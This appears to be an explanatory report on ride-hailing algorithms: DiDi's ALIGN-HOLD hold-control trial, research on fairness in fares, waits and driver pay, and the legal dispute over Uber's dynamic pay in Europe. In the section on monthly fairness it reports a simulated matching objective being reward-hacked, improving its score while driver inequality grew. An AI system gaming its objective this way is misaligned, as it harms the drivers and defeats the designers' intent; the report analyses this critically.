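If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model gives A a 73% probability of winning. Training minimises a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning option. If A led to the completed trip, the loss is 0.31. If B did, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction to bring the scores closer together. Adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss, because they depend only on differences between scores, so the scores rank decisions but do not measure how satisfied anyone was.

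In each training batch, 80% of the pairs come equally from the three kinds of comparison. The other 20% are pairs that are currently difficult for the model, excluding the most difficult tenth because their labels are more likely to be misleading. On data kept back from training, the finished model scored the completed trip higher in 84.5% of pairs.

DiDi then used these scores as the reward for training the hold policy in a simulator. Some outcomes are weak evidence of the quality of a match, because a passenger's plans may change or a driver may miss a notification. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many such cases had nearly the same score, whether or not they ended in a completed trip. Their filter detects a tall, narrow peak in the distribution of scores and excludes the cases inside it from the policy's training.

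The failed trips that the filter removed had shorter pickups, waits and journeys than those it kept. Zhang and colleagues infer that chance or unrecorded motives played a larger role in these failures. A driver could have ignored a short trip because it paid too little, so some of these failures may still have been meaningful.

ALIGN-HOLD still relies on some hand-set values. It turns the four levels into hold times using EXHOLD's method, which uses DiDi's weights for completed trips and cancellations.

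### The trial in Brazil

DiDi compared ALIGN-HOLD with EXHOLD for 28 days, from 31 May to 27 June 2026, in five Brazilian cities that together had about 100,000 requests a day.

| Outcome | Change compared with EXHOLD | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | +0.57% | Yes |
| Driver income | +0.64% | Yes |
| Passenger cancellations before a driver accepts | −1.85% | Yes |
| Passenger cancellations after a driver accepts | −2.07% | Yes |
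| Driver cancellations after accepting | −1.35% | No |
| Time from request to acceptance | −0.20% | No |

These are relative changes, so if 80,000 of 100,000 requests had ended in a completed trip, a rise of 0.57% would add 456 trips. Completion and driver income rose in all five cities, and by more at peak times. The overall share of pairings that the software held barely changed, so the gains came from holding different ones. DiDi now uses ALIGN-HOLD throughout its Brazilian market.

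DiDi divided the trial into 30-minute slices and used one system for all eligible requests in each slice, as in Lyft's switchback experiment. With this design, one slice can affect the next, a problem called carryover. For example, a 40-minute trip assigned under ALIGN-HOLD can end while EXHOLD is running, and the driver's new position can then affect EXHOLD's matches.

Carryover could bias the result in either direction. If ALIGN-HOLD leaves drivers in better places, EXHOLD benefits in the next slice and the trial understates the improvement. If ALIGN-HOLD completes more trips by using up free drivers, EXHOLD starts the next slice with fewer, and the trial overstates the improvement.

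Short slices also have an advantage, as Wen, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*. Rain can raise demand for hours, and frequent switching exposes both systems to it. They find that frequent switching generally makes the estimate more precise when carryover is weak, but that longer periods, up to a full day, work best when carryover is strong. They also report that ride-hailing experiments rarely last more than two weeks and typically find effects of 0.5% to 2%. DiDi's trial was therefore unusually long, and its gains were at the low end of the range.

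Nobody has shown which case applies to hold control. A hold lasts at most 30 seconds, but the trip that follows can move a driver across the city. Lyft's measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, DiDi alternated every three hours in an earlier test of its dispatch software and found that income in its smallest markets stayed flat or fell slightly. The company could repeat the ALIGN-HOLD trial with three-hour slices to check whether the gains persist. It could also apply the carryover tests in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026).

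### More completed trips, less income

DiDi also tested versions of ALIGN-HOLD with one component missing, again measured against EXHOLD:

| Version | Completion rate | Driver income |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.57% | +0.64% |
| Comparisons within the same request only | +0.25% | +0.16% |
| No extra weight on difficult pairs | +0.10% | −0.26% |
| No filtering of ambiguous feedback | +0.17% | −0.37% |

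Without the filter, passengers completed more trips but drivers earned less. If both figures cover the same requests, income per completed trip fell by about 0.5%. The software may have favoured shorter or cheaper trips, but this is a guess because Zhang and colleagues do not report the mix of trips.

The differences could also be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues give no significance tests for these versions. In a test as precise as the main trial, only changes above about 0.5% in income or about 0.3% in completion would be significant. But the pattern is harder to dismiss as noise because completion rose while income fell in two of the three reduced versions, and also in EXHOLD when DiDi removed the adjustment for waiting times.

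### How far completion is still a proxy

The reward model's training data don't directly mark one completed trip as better than another, even if one driver travels three minutes to a passenger and earns $10 while another travels 15 minutes and earns $6. The model can still give long pickups a lower score, but only because they more often end without a trip.

Suppose decision A has an 80% chance of leading to a completed trip and decision B has a 50% chance. A alone succeeds in 40% of cases (0.8 × 0.5) and B alone in 10% (0.2 × 0.5), so when exactly one succeeds, it is A 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores that best fit this 4-to-1 split differ by the logarithm of 4. A's odds of completion (4 to 1) are also four times B's (1 to 1), so with enough data from similar circumstances, the score becomes a measure of how likely a trip is to be completed. Zhang and colleagues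 call it a measure of experience, but it reflects passengers' and drivers' experience only as far as that affects completion.

The new reward lacks a distinction between failures that the old one included. In EXHOLD's values, a passenger's cancellation after acceptance is six times as bad as no response, partly because the driver may already have travelled towards the pickup. The preference pairs label both only as failures. Zhang and colleagues chose not to rank the failures because that would have brought back the hand-set trade-offs they wanted to avoid.

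Completion is a better target than a short matching wait, since fast matching doesn't help a passenger who gets no ride. It also suits DiDi, which earns money from fares only when trips are completed. But a driver may complete a badly paid trip because there is no better offer, and a passenger may accept a long wait because there is no bus.

The trial does not show whether such trips became more common. Zhang and colleagues report no passenger ratings, pickup waits or hourly pay. The rise in driver income does not account for extra time or fuel, and it could hide losses for some drivers. Pickups may well have become shorter, because ALIGN-HOLD more often delays pairings with long pickups.

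Some passengers and drivers may also bear more of the delays. Compared with EXHOLD, ALIGN-HOLD holds more pairings in which the passenger has already waited a long time, and more with a low historical acceptance rate. If that rate reflects a driver's own record, drivers who turn down many offers may now lose some requests to other drivers during the delay. Gojek's first matching model had a similar problem. ALIGN-HOLD also holds more pairings in areas with few drivers and requests. The section on matching objectives covers such differences between districts.

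DiDi could train the reward model to compare completed trips with one another, using ratings, pickup times and drivers' hourly pay. Someone at the company would then have to decide how much each should count.

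## Who gets served and who earns under different matching objectives

DiDi's results in Brazil are totals and averages for whole cities, which can hide losses for some neighbourhoods and drivers. Researchers also study how fares, waits and earnings are distributed. Field data can reveal differences between neighbourhoods and groups, but rarely their cause. In a simulation, researchers can change the matching objective and keep everything else the same.

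### Fares across Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to disclose their trips and fares, and publishes the records without passengers' identities. For *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy’s Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) collected 100.7 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. They analysed about 68 million, leaving out shared rides and incomplete records. They calculated the average fare per mile for each census tract and compared it with census data on the residents.

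They measured each association as an effect size. For example, they split the tracts into those with more and those with less than 20% non-white residents, and divided the difference in average fares by the standard deviation. They repeated this at other percentages and took a weighted average of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In this table, a positive number means higher fares per mile:

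| Neighbourhoods with more residents who are | Trips starting there | Trips ending there |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white | +0.22 | +0.32 |
| Below the poverty line | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| Under 40 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Educated beyond high school | +0.24 | +0.15 (not significant) |

Higher demand may explain the fares in younger and better-educated neighbourhoods, where people use ride-hailing more, but it cannot explain the fares in non-white and poorer neighbourhoods, which had fewer trips per unit of area.

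Slow traffic may be part of the reason, because fares depend on time as well as distance, and trips to these neighbourhoods took longer per mile. Trip length could also matter, because a fixed charge makes short trips more expensive per mile. If a fare is $3 plus $1 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $2.50 a mile and a ten-mile trip $1.30. Pandey and Caliskan did not adjust for trip length. Taxi fares also include a fixed charge, but they had no significant association with the population of the neighbourhood where a trip began. That suggests trip length is not the whole explanation, although the taxi data covered fewer tracts and probably different kinds of trips.

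Surge pricing could also raise fares where drivers are scarce, either because drivers avoid the area or because the company draws them elsewhere. An anonymous Uber driver gave Pandey and Caliskan a screenshot of zones where Uber was paying bonuses, and said that prices had surged in nearby low-income areas after the bonuses began. The neighbouring areas included Austin, where 95% of residents are non-white. If the driver is right, higher fares in Austin were a side effect of increasing driver presence in the bonus zones, but one screenshot is not enough to establish that.

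Pandey and Caliskan call the differences "AI bias", their term for any association between fares and a neighbourhood's population, intended or not. Their data contain only completed rides, with no records of unfilled requests or free drivers, so they could not separate the effects of the pricing formula, drivers' choices and the company's objective.

### Waits and cancellations in Los Angeles

*The Equalizer*, in Transfers Magazine, describes more favourable findings from Anne Brown's research in Los Angeles. Lyft provided records of all 6.3 million trips it served in the county between September and November 2016. These trips covered census tracts home to 99.8% of the population. After adjusting for other neighbourhood features, Brown found no evidence that Lyft provided less service in poor areas. People in low-income and majority-Black neighbourhoods, which taxis had historically avoided,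 took more Lyft trips each.

Lyft users took more trips where fewer households had a car, which suggests that the service widened access to cars where people most lacked it. But frequent use can also mean that people have no alternative, and the trip records leave out anyone who requested a ride and did not get one. People in majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods took fewer trips, perhaps because fewer people there had smartphones or bank accounts.

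Brown tested how companies treated individual passengers by having 18 students request more than 1,700 rides over nine weeks in late 2017. The students were similar in age, dress and passenger rating, and all travelled from the same two places. They requested Uber and Lyft rides by app and taxis by phone.

| | Uber and Lyft | Taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 5.6 minutes | 24.3 minutes |
| Requests that ended without a ride | 0.3% | nearly 20% |
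| Extra wait for Black passengers compared with white passengers | 52 seconds (Uber), 64 seconds (Lyft) | 10.5 minutes |
| Extra cancellations for Black passengers, in percentage points | 4 | 11 |

Ride-hailing therefore narrowed the racial gap without closing it. The remaining gap is more likely to come from drivers' choices than from differences in demand or distance, since the students travelled from the same places. Lyft drivers saw a passenger's name and photo before accepting, while Uber drivers saw the name only afterwards. A separate audit in Boston, which Pandey and Caliskan cite, found that passengers with African-American-sounding names had more than twice as many cancellations as those with white-sounding names.

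When a driver cancelled, the software nearly always found another, so the passenger waited longer instead of losing the ride. Finding a replacement helps passengers, but it also means a company tracking only completed trips would see almost nothing wrong. The audit cannot show how drivers treat passengers at the edge of the city, because both pickup points were central.

### Later evidence on fares and pay

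In *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also studied Chicago, asking whether ride-hailing passengers paid more than they would have in a taxi. They trained a model on 81 million ride-hailing trips from 2023 and used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost with a ride-hailing company. The estimate was clearly below the taxi fare for about 15% of the trips and clearly above it for less than 1%. For the rest, the model's typical error of more than $5 was too large to show which service was cheaper. The study compared services, not neighbourhoods, so it does not test Pandey and Caliskan's finding.

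Liu and colleagues also studied drivers' pay, using a 2021 city survey with 7,021 responses, of which only about 3,000 were usable for most questions. Reported hourly pay varied with drivers' race, health insurance, time on the platform and weekly hours, but not significantly with their age or education. Asian drivers had the lowest median, at $12 to $13 an hour. The survey cannot show whether the matching software caused these differences, because drivers also choose when and where to work. Some drivers may also have misremembered their pay, and those who answered may not be typical.

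### More rides or higher earnings

Simulations can test what happens when only the objective changes. *Learn to Earn* (Chaudhari, Byers and Terzi, 2020) simulates software that directs idle taxi drivers in New York to wait where they are or move to another part of the city. The simulations use records of more than 232,000 taxi rides from one Monday in September 2015 and usually include 5,000 drivers.

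Chaudhari and colleagues trained the software once to maximise drivers' earnings after costs such as fuel, and once to maximise the number of requests served. The second version received one point for each pickup and lost one for each unsuccessful wait, so an $8 ride counted as much as a $40 ride. Drivers following this version could earn over $1 less per ride. They suggest that serving the extra passengers took drivers to places where they earned less afterwards. When there were more drivers than needed, both versions served a similar share of requests, but a gap in earnings per ride remained.

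A loss of $1 a ride comes to $40 a day for a driver who completes 40 rides. The loss could be smaller if the driver completed more rides under the second objective. The simulation also uses street-hailed taxi trips, so it contains no requests from people who couldn't find a taxi.

### Two measures of fairness

*Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (Raman, Shah and Dickerson, 2021) reports the minimum and variance of the service rate (the share of requests served) across neighbourhoods and of income across drivers.

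The lowest service rate describes the worst-served neighbourhood:

lowest service rate = min over *j* of (*h*ⱼ / *k*ⱼ)

Here *k*ⱼ is the number of requests that start in neighbourhood *j*, and *h*ⱼ is the number of those the platform serves. Suppose the platform serves 810 of 900 requests in the centre and 40 of 100 at the edge of the city. It serves 85% of requests overall, but the lowest rate for any neighbourhood is 40%. Calculating that lowest rate requires records of unfilled requests. California collects these by census tract for wheelchair-accessible rides, but Chicago does not publish them for ordinary rides.

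The variance of income shows how widely drivers' earnings differ:

spread of income = (1/*n*) × Σ(πᵢ − π̄)²

Here *n* is the number of drivers, πᵢ is the income of driver *i* and π̄ is the average income. If three drivers earn $120, $160 and $200, the average is $160 and the spread is (40² + 0² + 40²) / 3 ≈ 1,067. The square root of the spread is the standard deviation, about $33 in this example.

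Both measures leave things out. A request counts as served whether the passenger waited two minutes or twenty. Three drivers who earn $50 each have a spread of zero, although all of them earn less than before. The spread also doesn't distinguish between a driver who earns less by choosing to work fewer hours and one who waits all day for a trip.

### What happens when the nearest driver gets the trip

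*Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (Bokányi and Hannák, 2019) simulates identical drivers who all work the same 40-hour week. The software matches each passenger with the nearest free driver within a kilometre. Any difference in income therefore comes from where drivers happen to be when requests arrive.

Bokányi and Hannák measured inequality in earnings with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. At the lowest level of demand, the coefficient was 0.18 with five taxis per square kilometre and 0.45 with 25. When passengers requested 60% of the distance that the taxis could drive, the coefficient fell to about 0.01 at every density tested. Keeping many drivers idle can therefore make earnings depend more on luck, as well as lowering the average.

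The pattern of trips also affects the Gini coefficient, which was still 0.38 at that higher level of demand when most passengers travelled outwards from the centre. The nearest-driver rule kept assigning trips to cars near the centre, while drivers who had dropped passengers at the edge were stranded there.

In this model, luck would even out over a long enough period, but Bokányi and Hannák note that many drivers have weekly costs to cover, and that early differences can grow if they affect a driver's later opportunities. Their simulation does not include that feedback.

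Real data also show large differences in drivers' income. *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega and colleagues, 2019) analyses a month of records from 2016, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs on a taxi app in a large Asian city. The app always chose the nearest available taxi, and only about 20% of the drivers' capacity was in use. The lower-earning half of the drivers received 28% of the income, while the top fifth received 40%.

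Some of these drivers simply worked more. The inequality index that Sühr and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 52% of average income, or 41% after adjusting for the time each driver was active. Differences in hours therefore explain only part of the inequality. Income is estimated as kilometres driven with a passenger minus kilometres driven to pickups.

### Fairness over a month instead of per trip

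A single match cannot be fair to every driver, since only one gets the trip. Sühr and colleagues propose evening out drivers' income per active hour over weeks or months. A driver can then make up for a bad day later, and the software does not have to send a distant car every time to equalize income.

They simulated several ways of doing this with the same month of jobs. The table compares three of them with the nearest-driver rule.

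| Rule | Total driver income | Inequality in income per active hour | Total distance to pickups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver with the lowest hourly income chooses first | −42% | −97% | +194% |
| Equal weight on fairness to drivers and to passengers | +1.0% | −0.8% | −4.4% |
| All weight on fairness to drivers | −2.7% | +444% | +13% |

Letting the worst-off driver choose first made hourly incomes almost equal, but mostly by making drivers poorer. They spent much more time driving to distant passengers, who waited longer.

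The rule that considered only fairness to drivers made inequality far worse. Its objective adds up how far each driver's hourly average falls below the highest average any driver has reached. A trip worth 10 km raises the average of a driver with 10 hours on the app by 1 km per hour, but that of a driver with 100 hours by only 0.1, so giving the trip to the newer driver reduces the total more. The software kept favoring newer drivers, and those who had been active for more than nine days ended up with almost nothing per hour. This is reward hacking, because each match improved the score while the inequality the score was meant to reduce kept growing. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with others who are currently free.

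Giving equal weight to passengers avoided the problem, because the objective then rewarded choosing nearby drivers, including those who had worked for longer. It also improved every measure slightly, though Sühr and colleagues warn that part of the gain came from where drivers happened to end up in this dataset.

Bokányi and Hannák had more success with a rule that gives each trip to the lowest-earning driver within a kilometre of the passenger. It narrowed income differences in every city layout they tested without reducing average income. When most trips went outwards, it raised average income because it used drivers who would otherwise have been stranded. The distance limit probably explains much of the contrast with Sühr and colleagues' results, where letting the worst-off drivers choose first increased the median pickup distance from about 1 km to 3.9 km.

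### Fifty drivers or two hundred

The best objective can also depend on how many drivers are available. Raman and colleagues simulated shared rides in New York, with up to four passengers in each car. They divided the city into ten neighbourhoods and used taxi trips from 4 April 2016 as requests. Their software pursued one of four objectives:

- the number of requests served
- drivers' total income
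- total income, minus a penalty for differences in service rates between neighbourhoods
- total income, minus a penalty for the spread of income between drivers

With 50 drivers, the penalty on income spread produced the highest service rate, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. With 200 drivers, maximising requests served did best on both measures.

Raman and colleagues offer a likely explanation. To keep incomes similar, the software tends to choose short, cheap trips, which leave drivers free to serve more people. With 200 drivers, there are not enough short trips for all of them. Even 200 cars can serve only a small share of New York's demand, so a real platform cannot use this result to decide at what number of drivers to change its objective.

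The penalty on income spread did not help the poorest drivers. With 200 drivers, it narrowed the income gaps but lowered every driver's income. No objective gave the lowest earners more than they received when the software maximised requests served.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The objective is:

score = total income − λ × spread of income

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the software can choose between these two sets of matches:

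| | Drivers' incomes | Total | Spread | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $120, $160, $200 | $480 | 1,067 | 373 | 267 |
| Plan B | $110, $115, $120 | $345 | 17 | 343 | 342 |

When λ is 0.1, the software chooses Plan A. When λ is 0.2, it chooses Plan B, although all three drivers earn less than under Plan A. A designer who cares about the poorest driver could maximise the lowest income instead. That would favour Plan A, where the lowest income is $120.

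In Raman and colleagues' simulation with 200 drivers, maximising the number of requests served also produced the highest total income. *Learn to Earn* found lower earnings per ride, but the two results are compatible because serving more passengers can raise total income even if each ride pays less. The simulations differ in other ways, such as whether passengers share cars.

### Sharing the money instead of the trips

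Raman and colleagues also tested a way to reduce inequality without changing the matches. Each driver pays part of their income into a pool, and the platform shares it among drivers who earned less than they contributed to the service. The researchers measure contributions with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each driver adds to the total over every order in which the drivers could join the group.

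Suppose there are two requests, worth $10 and $5. Anna can take only the first, Carla only the second, and Ben either one. If Anna and Ben get the trips, Carla earns nothing under the usual payment per trip. The Shapley values are $5.83 each for Anna and Ben and $3.33 for Carla, who gets a share because she could have served a passenger if Ben had not been there. Shapley values therefore assign a dollar value to driver presence, which payment per trip does not.

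In the simulation, drivers could keep 50% to 90% of their income and most would still earn close to their Shapley value. At 90%, drivers whose contribution doubled would earn about 80% more on average, so they would still have a reason to work. A real platform would have to persuade its higher earners to accept the deductions, which the simulation does not model.

### Newer methods

Raman and colleagues have to retrain their software whenever they change the weight on fairness. Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, avoid this by adding a bonus to the score of each possible match:

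new score = old score + β × (average service rate − service rate for this route)

A route here is a pickup area paired with a destination area. If the average service rate is 80%, the rate for one route is 60% and β is 2, a request on that route gets a bonus of 0.4. Serving any request is worth 1 before the software adds its estimate of future benefits, so the bonus can decide a close choice without outweighing all other considerations. A similar term favours drivers with below-average incomes.

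Kumar and colleagues tested 175 combinations of settings in a simulation of Manhattan with 1,000 vehicles. They measured the overall service rate, and used two measures of fairness for passengers and two for drivers. Fifteen combinations beat software designed only for efficiency on all five measures, and all 15 gave fairness a fairly small weight. Bonuses for disadvantaged groups usually worked better alone than with penalties. Adding penalties could equalise service further but left more requests unserved. The simulation assumes that every driver works for 24 hours, so it offers little evidence about fairness between full-time and part-time drivers.

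*HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) considers both passengers' waits and drivers' preferences. Its reward falls when passengers wait longer and when waits in an area differ from a benchmark for that place and time. It treats drivers' preferences as a constraint, limiting how often the software sends drivers to areas they normally avoid. If the software exceeds the limit, the penalty for doing so rises, much like the self-adjusting penalty in the San Francisco simulations.

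Jiang and colleagues tested HCRide on recorded orders from Shenzhen and New York. The table compares it with a simple method that minimises total waiting time at each moment.

| | Shenzhen | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Average passenger wait | −5.5% | −7.2% |
| Unfairness in waits between areas | −13.4% | −15.1% |
| Unfairness in waits within areas | −16.7% | −20.0% |
| Trips to areas that drivers normally avoid | −19.5% | −24.4% |

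In Shenzhen, the simple method sent drivers to areas they normally avoid on 18.2% of trips. HCRide reduced this to about 14.7%, just within the 15% limit Jiang and colleagues set.

The benchmark for a fair wait rises with the number of passengers for each driver who prefers to work in the area. Suppose two areas have equal demand, but half as many drivers prefer to work in one of them. If a fair wait is four minutes in the popular area, it is eight in the other. This definition is realistic about supply, but it is open to question because longer waits count as fair in neighbourhoods that drivers avoid.

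HCRide also infers drivers' preferences from where they have worked before, but some drivers may have gone to those areas only because earlier software sent them there. Jiang and colleagues do not report drivers' incomes, so their results cannot show whether respecting these preferences costs drivers money.

### What companies have tested on live platforms

All the comparisons of objectives in this section are simulations, even those that use real trip records, so none shows how drivers and passengers would respond to a new objective. Drivers might refuse the trips that a fairness rule gives them, or work fewer hours if it lowers their pay. The simulations also use a common formula for drivers' pay, whereas Uber sets pay individually in Europe. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their method without enough testing, because it could affect drivers' livelihoods.

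The live experiments by Lyft and DiDi tested systems designed mainly to complete more trips or raise earnings. DiDi's 2026 trials of GenMatch and ALIGN-HOLD are more recent than HCRide, but they report changes in overall income and completion, not the lowest service rate or how much income varied between drivers. Gojek has a live system with a setting for fairness to drivers, but the company has not published its effects.

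Kumar and colleagues' bonus would be relatively easy to test, because a company could add it to its existing scores and switch it on and off for whole regions, as Lyft did with its new matching system. The company already records requests, trips and pay, so it could report service rates by neighbourhood and the distribution of drivers' earnings per logged-in hour. It would have to run each version for long periods to see whether drivers changed their hours or moved to different areas.

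## Uber's dynamic pay in Europe: finding out what a system optimises

Researchers choose the objective in a simulation, but outsiders studying a real platform see only trips and payments, and have to infer from them what the software optimises. In Europe, this question has led to a legal dispute over Uber's replacement of fixed pay rates with amounts that its software sets for each trip, a system drivers call dynamic pay. A drivers' group is suing Uber in Amsterdam, claiming that the system cuts drivers' pay to increase the company's profits. Uber denies this.

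### From fixed rates to a price for each trip

Uber used to calculate UK fares from a trip's distance and duration, and kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. At the later rate, the driver received £15 of a £20 fare. If the fare went up, the driver's pay rose in proportion.

Uber changed this in two steps. It first introduced upfront pricing, setting the price before the trip begins. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, this began in 2020 in the Netherlands, the UK and other European markets. Uber then separated drivers' pay from passengers' fares, so its share now varies from trip to trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) dates this second step to February 2023 in London and the following months in the rest of the UK. Worker Info Exchange International dates it to 2022, perhaps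 because passengers began paying Uber directly in February 2022 and the commission charge disappeared from drivers' records.

The fare and the driver's pay now depend on the pickup point, the destination, the time, the probability of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. A trip that costs the passenger £20 might earn one driver £10 and another £22, and Uber loses money in the second case. Before accepting a trip, drivers see their pay but not the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about the fare. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average share of their fares for each week, but not its share of each fare.

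Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was increasingly using drivers' preferences and behaviour, with a focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This could mean that Uber adjusts pay for each driver, or mainly that it chooses which trips to offer each driver.

### What drivers' own records show

Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people the right to a copy of the personal data companies hold about them. Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, used this right to study Uber's dynamic pay, working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that made the requests on drivers' behalf. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips made by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver.

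A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts the drive to the pickup and the trip itself. A British employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver is logged in and available. Between 2020 and 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and maintenance.

Pay fell by both measures in the year after dynamic pay arrived. These figures are adjusted for inflation, and the last row follows from the first two:

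| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting for requests | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting for requests | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Utilisation, counting the drive to the pickup | 60% | 53% | −7 percentage points |

If utilisation had stayed at 60%, drivers would have earned about £21.54 for each logged-in hour, so longer waits account for roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly earnings. In most months since 2023, drivers in the sample spent more time waiting for requests than carrying passengers.

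A recruitment drive, rather than the new pay formula, may have caused drivers' longer waits. Drivers who met the researchers gave this explanation, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers. If they are right, hourly pay would have fallen under the old formula too.

### Uber's share of the fare

Uber has said that its share of fares has been stable for many years. The average share in the data was still 25% after the change, but the median was 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half.

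Uber can keep more of what passengers pay even if its average share per trip stays the same. Suppose it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. At a flat 25%, it would keep £12.50.

Binns and colleagues calculated how much Uber kept, after paying the driver, for each hour a driver spent on trips. It was £8.47 from January 2020 to February 2022 and £11.70 from March 2023 to October 2024, an increase of 38%. The amount is not profit, because Uber has other costs. Binns and colleagues do not describe these amounts as adjusted for inflation, which was high in those years, so the real increase may be smaller. Records from the year between the two periods do not reliably show what passengers paid.

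The study also reports that on trips where Uber took a larger share, passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less. It concludes that drivers are worse off on expensive trips. But this does not follow, because sorting trips by Uber's share would produce the same pattern even if pay had nothing to do with the fare. In this invented example, each fare occurs once with each level of pay:

| Fare per minute | Driver's pay per minute | Uber's share |
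|---|---|---|
| £1.20 | £1.00 | 17% |
| £1.20 | £0.80 | 33% |
| £1.60 | £1.00 | 38% |
| £1.60 | £0.80 | 50% |

Uber's share is largest on trips with a high fare and low pay, although drivers average 90p a minute at either fare. To find out whether the software pays less on expensive trips, the researchers would have to group trips by fare instead.

Uber leaves out passenger discounts and third-party fees when it calculates its share for the weekly figures it gives drivers. Binns and colleagues instead count the full fare before discounts, so their figure can be higher than Uber's for the same trips.

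Evidence from the United States points to a similar share. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) collected records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, of which the platform kept $7.44, or 30%. The rides date from January 2017 to November 2024, so they cover several pricing systems. Uber does not publish when or where it switched between them, and says on its website that it may test prices in ways it does not describe.

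### Winners, losers and predictability

Binns and colleagues looked at the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after. Counting waiting time as working time, their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Hourly pay fell for 93 of the drivers and rose for 21. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, then their pay diverged, though the gap narrowed towards the end of 2024. The groups did not differ clearly in hours worked or experience.

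Some of this divergence would occur under any pay system. If researchers group drivers by whether their pay rose or fell, the two groups' averages will separate even when the changes are due to luck. But luck would not normally leave more than four fifths of drivers worse off.

The study's claim that pay became less predictable is weaker. The researchers trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as its distance and time of day, and scored them with R². A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative score means the model did worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues take this to mean that drivers' experience had lost much of its value.

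However, a model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If dynamic pay had made old patterns useless, these models should have failed too. The score of −54 may have more to do with the 2022 records, from the year Uber's data system changed, than with dynamic pay. A model trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 pay well (0.89), so drivers could probably learn the new patterns.

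Binns and colleagues acknowledge two broader limits. The 258 drivers are a small part of about 100,000 in the UK, and people who ask a campaigning organisation for help may be unhappier with Uber than most. The study is also good evidence that these drivers earned less for their time, but not that the pay software was the reason, because it cannot separate the effect of dynamic pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

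### The collective action in Amsterdam

On 2 September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International, a Dutch foundation, filed a collective action against Uber at the District Court in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. According to Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026), the foundation represents several thousand drivers in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland and Romania.

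The foundation makes these allegations:

- **Automated decisions:** Uber's software decides which trips drivers are offered and what they pay without human involvement. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026) reports that the claim also alleges profiling. The GDPR restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people.
- **Training data:** Uber had no right to use drivers' personal data to train its algorithms, according to the summons by WIE International.
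- **Transparency:** Uber does not properly explain how it sets pay.
- **Transfers:** Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without the safeguards that the law requires.

The foundation wants compensation and an end to the practices. It commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses. This table combines the figures in Noovo Info's report with those in Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300*:

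| Oxera's estimates | UK | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers who lost income | 66.7% | 48% |
| Average loss per affected driver | £5,337 a year since 2021 | €7,508 a year since 2022 |
| Fall in affected drivers' real hourly pay | £3.44 | €7.15 |

These losses are averages for only the drivers who lost pay. If the other third of UK drivers neither gained nor lost, the average loss across all UK drivers would be about £3,560. If some of them gained, it would be smaller. In the Netherlands, slightly more than half the drivers did not lose pay. The court will need to know how Oxera estimated what each driver would have earned under the old system, since pay also varies for reasons unrelated to the software.

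Uber "categorically" rejected the allegations, although it had not yet seen the complaint. A spokesman told Agence France-Presse that drivers can accept or refuse each trip and know in advance where it goes and how much they will earn. He said that most of the fare still goes to drivers and that Uber's percentage has remained stable.

Both sides have money at stake in the case. A litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, is paying for it and can take up to 25% of drivers' compensation if Uber does not cover its fee. Worker Info Exchange helped design the Oxford study and supplied the data, so the study is not independent of the campaign, though the researchers report no competing interests.

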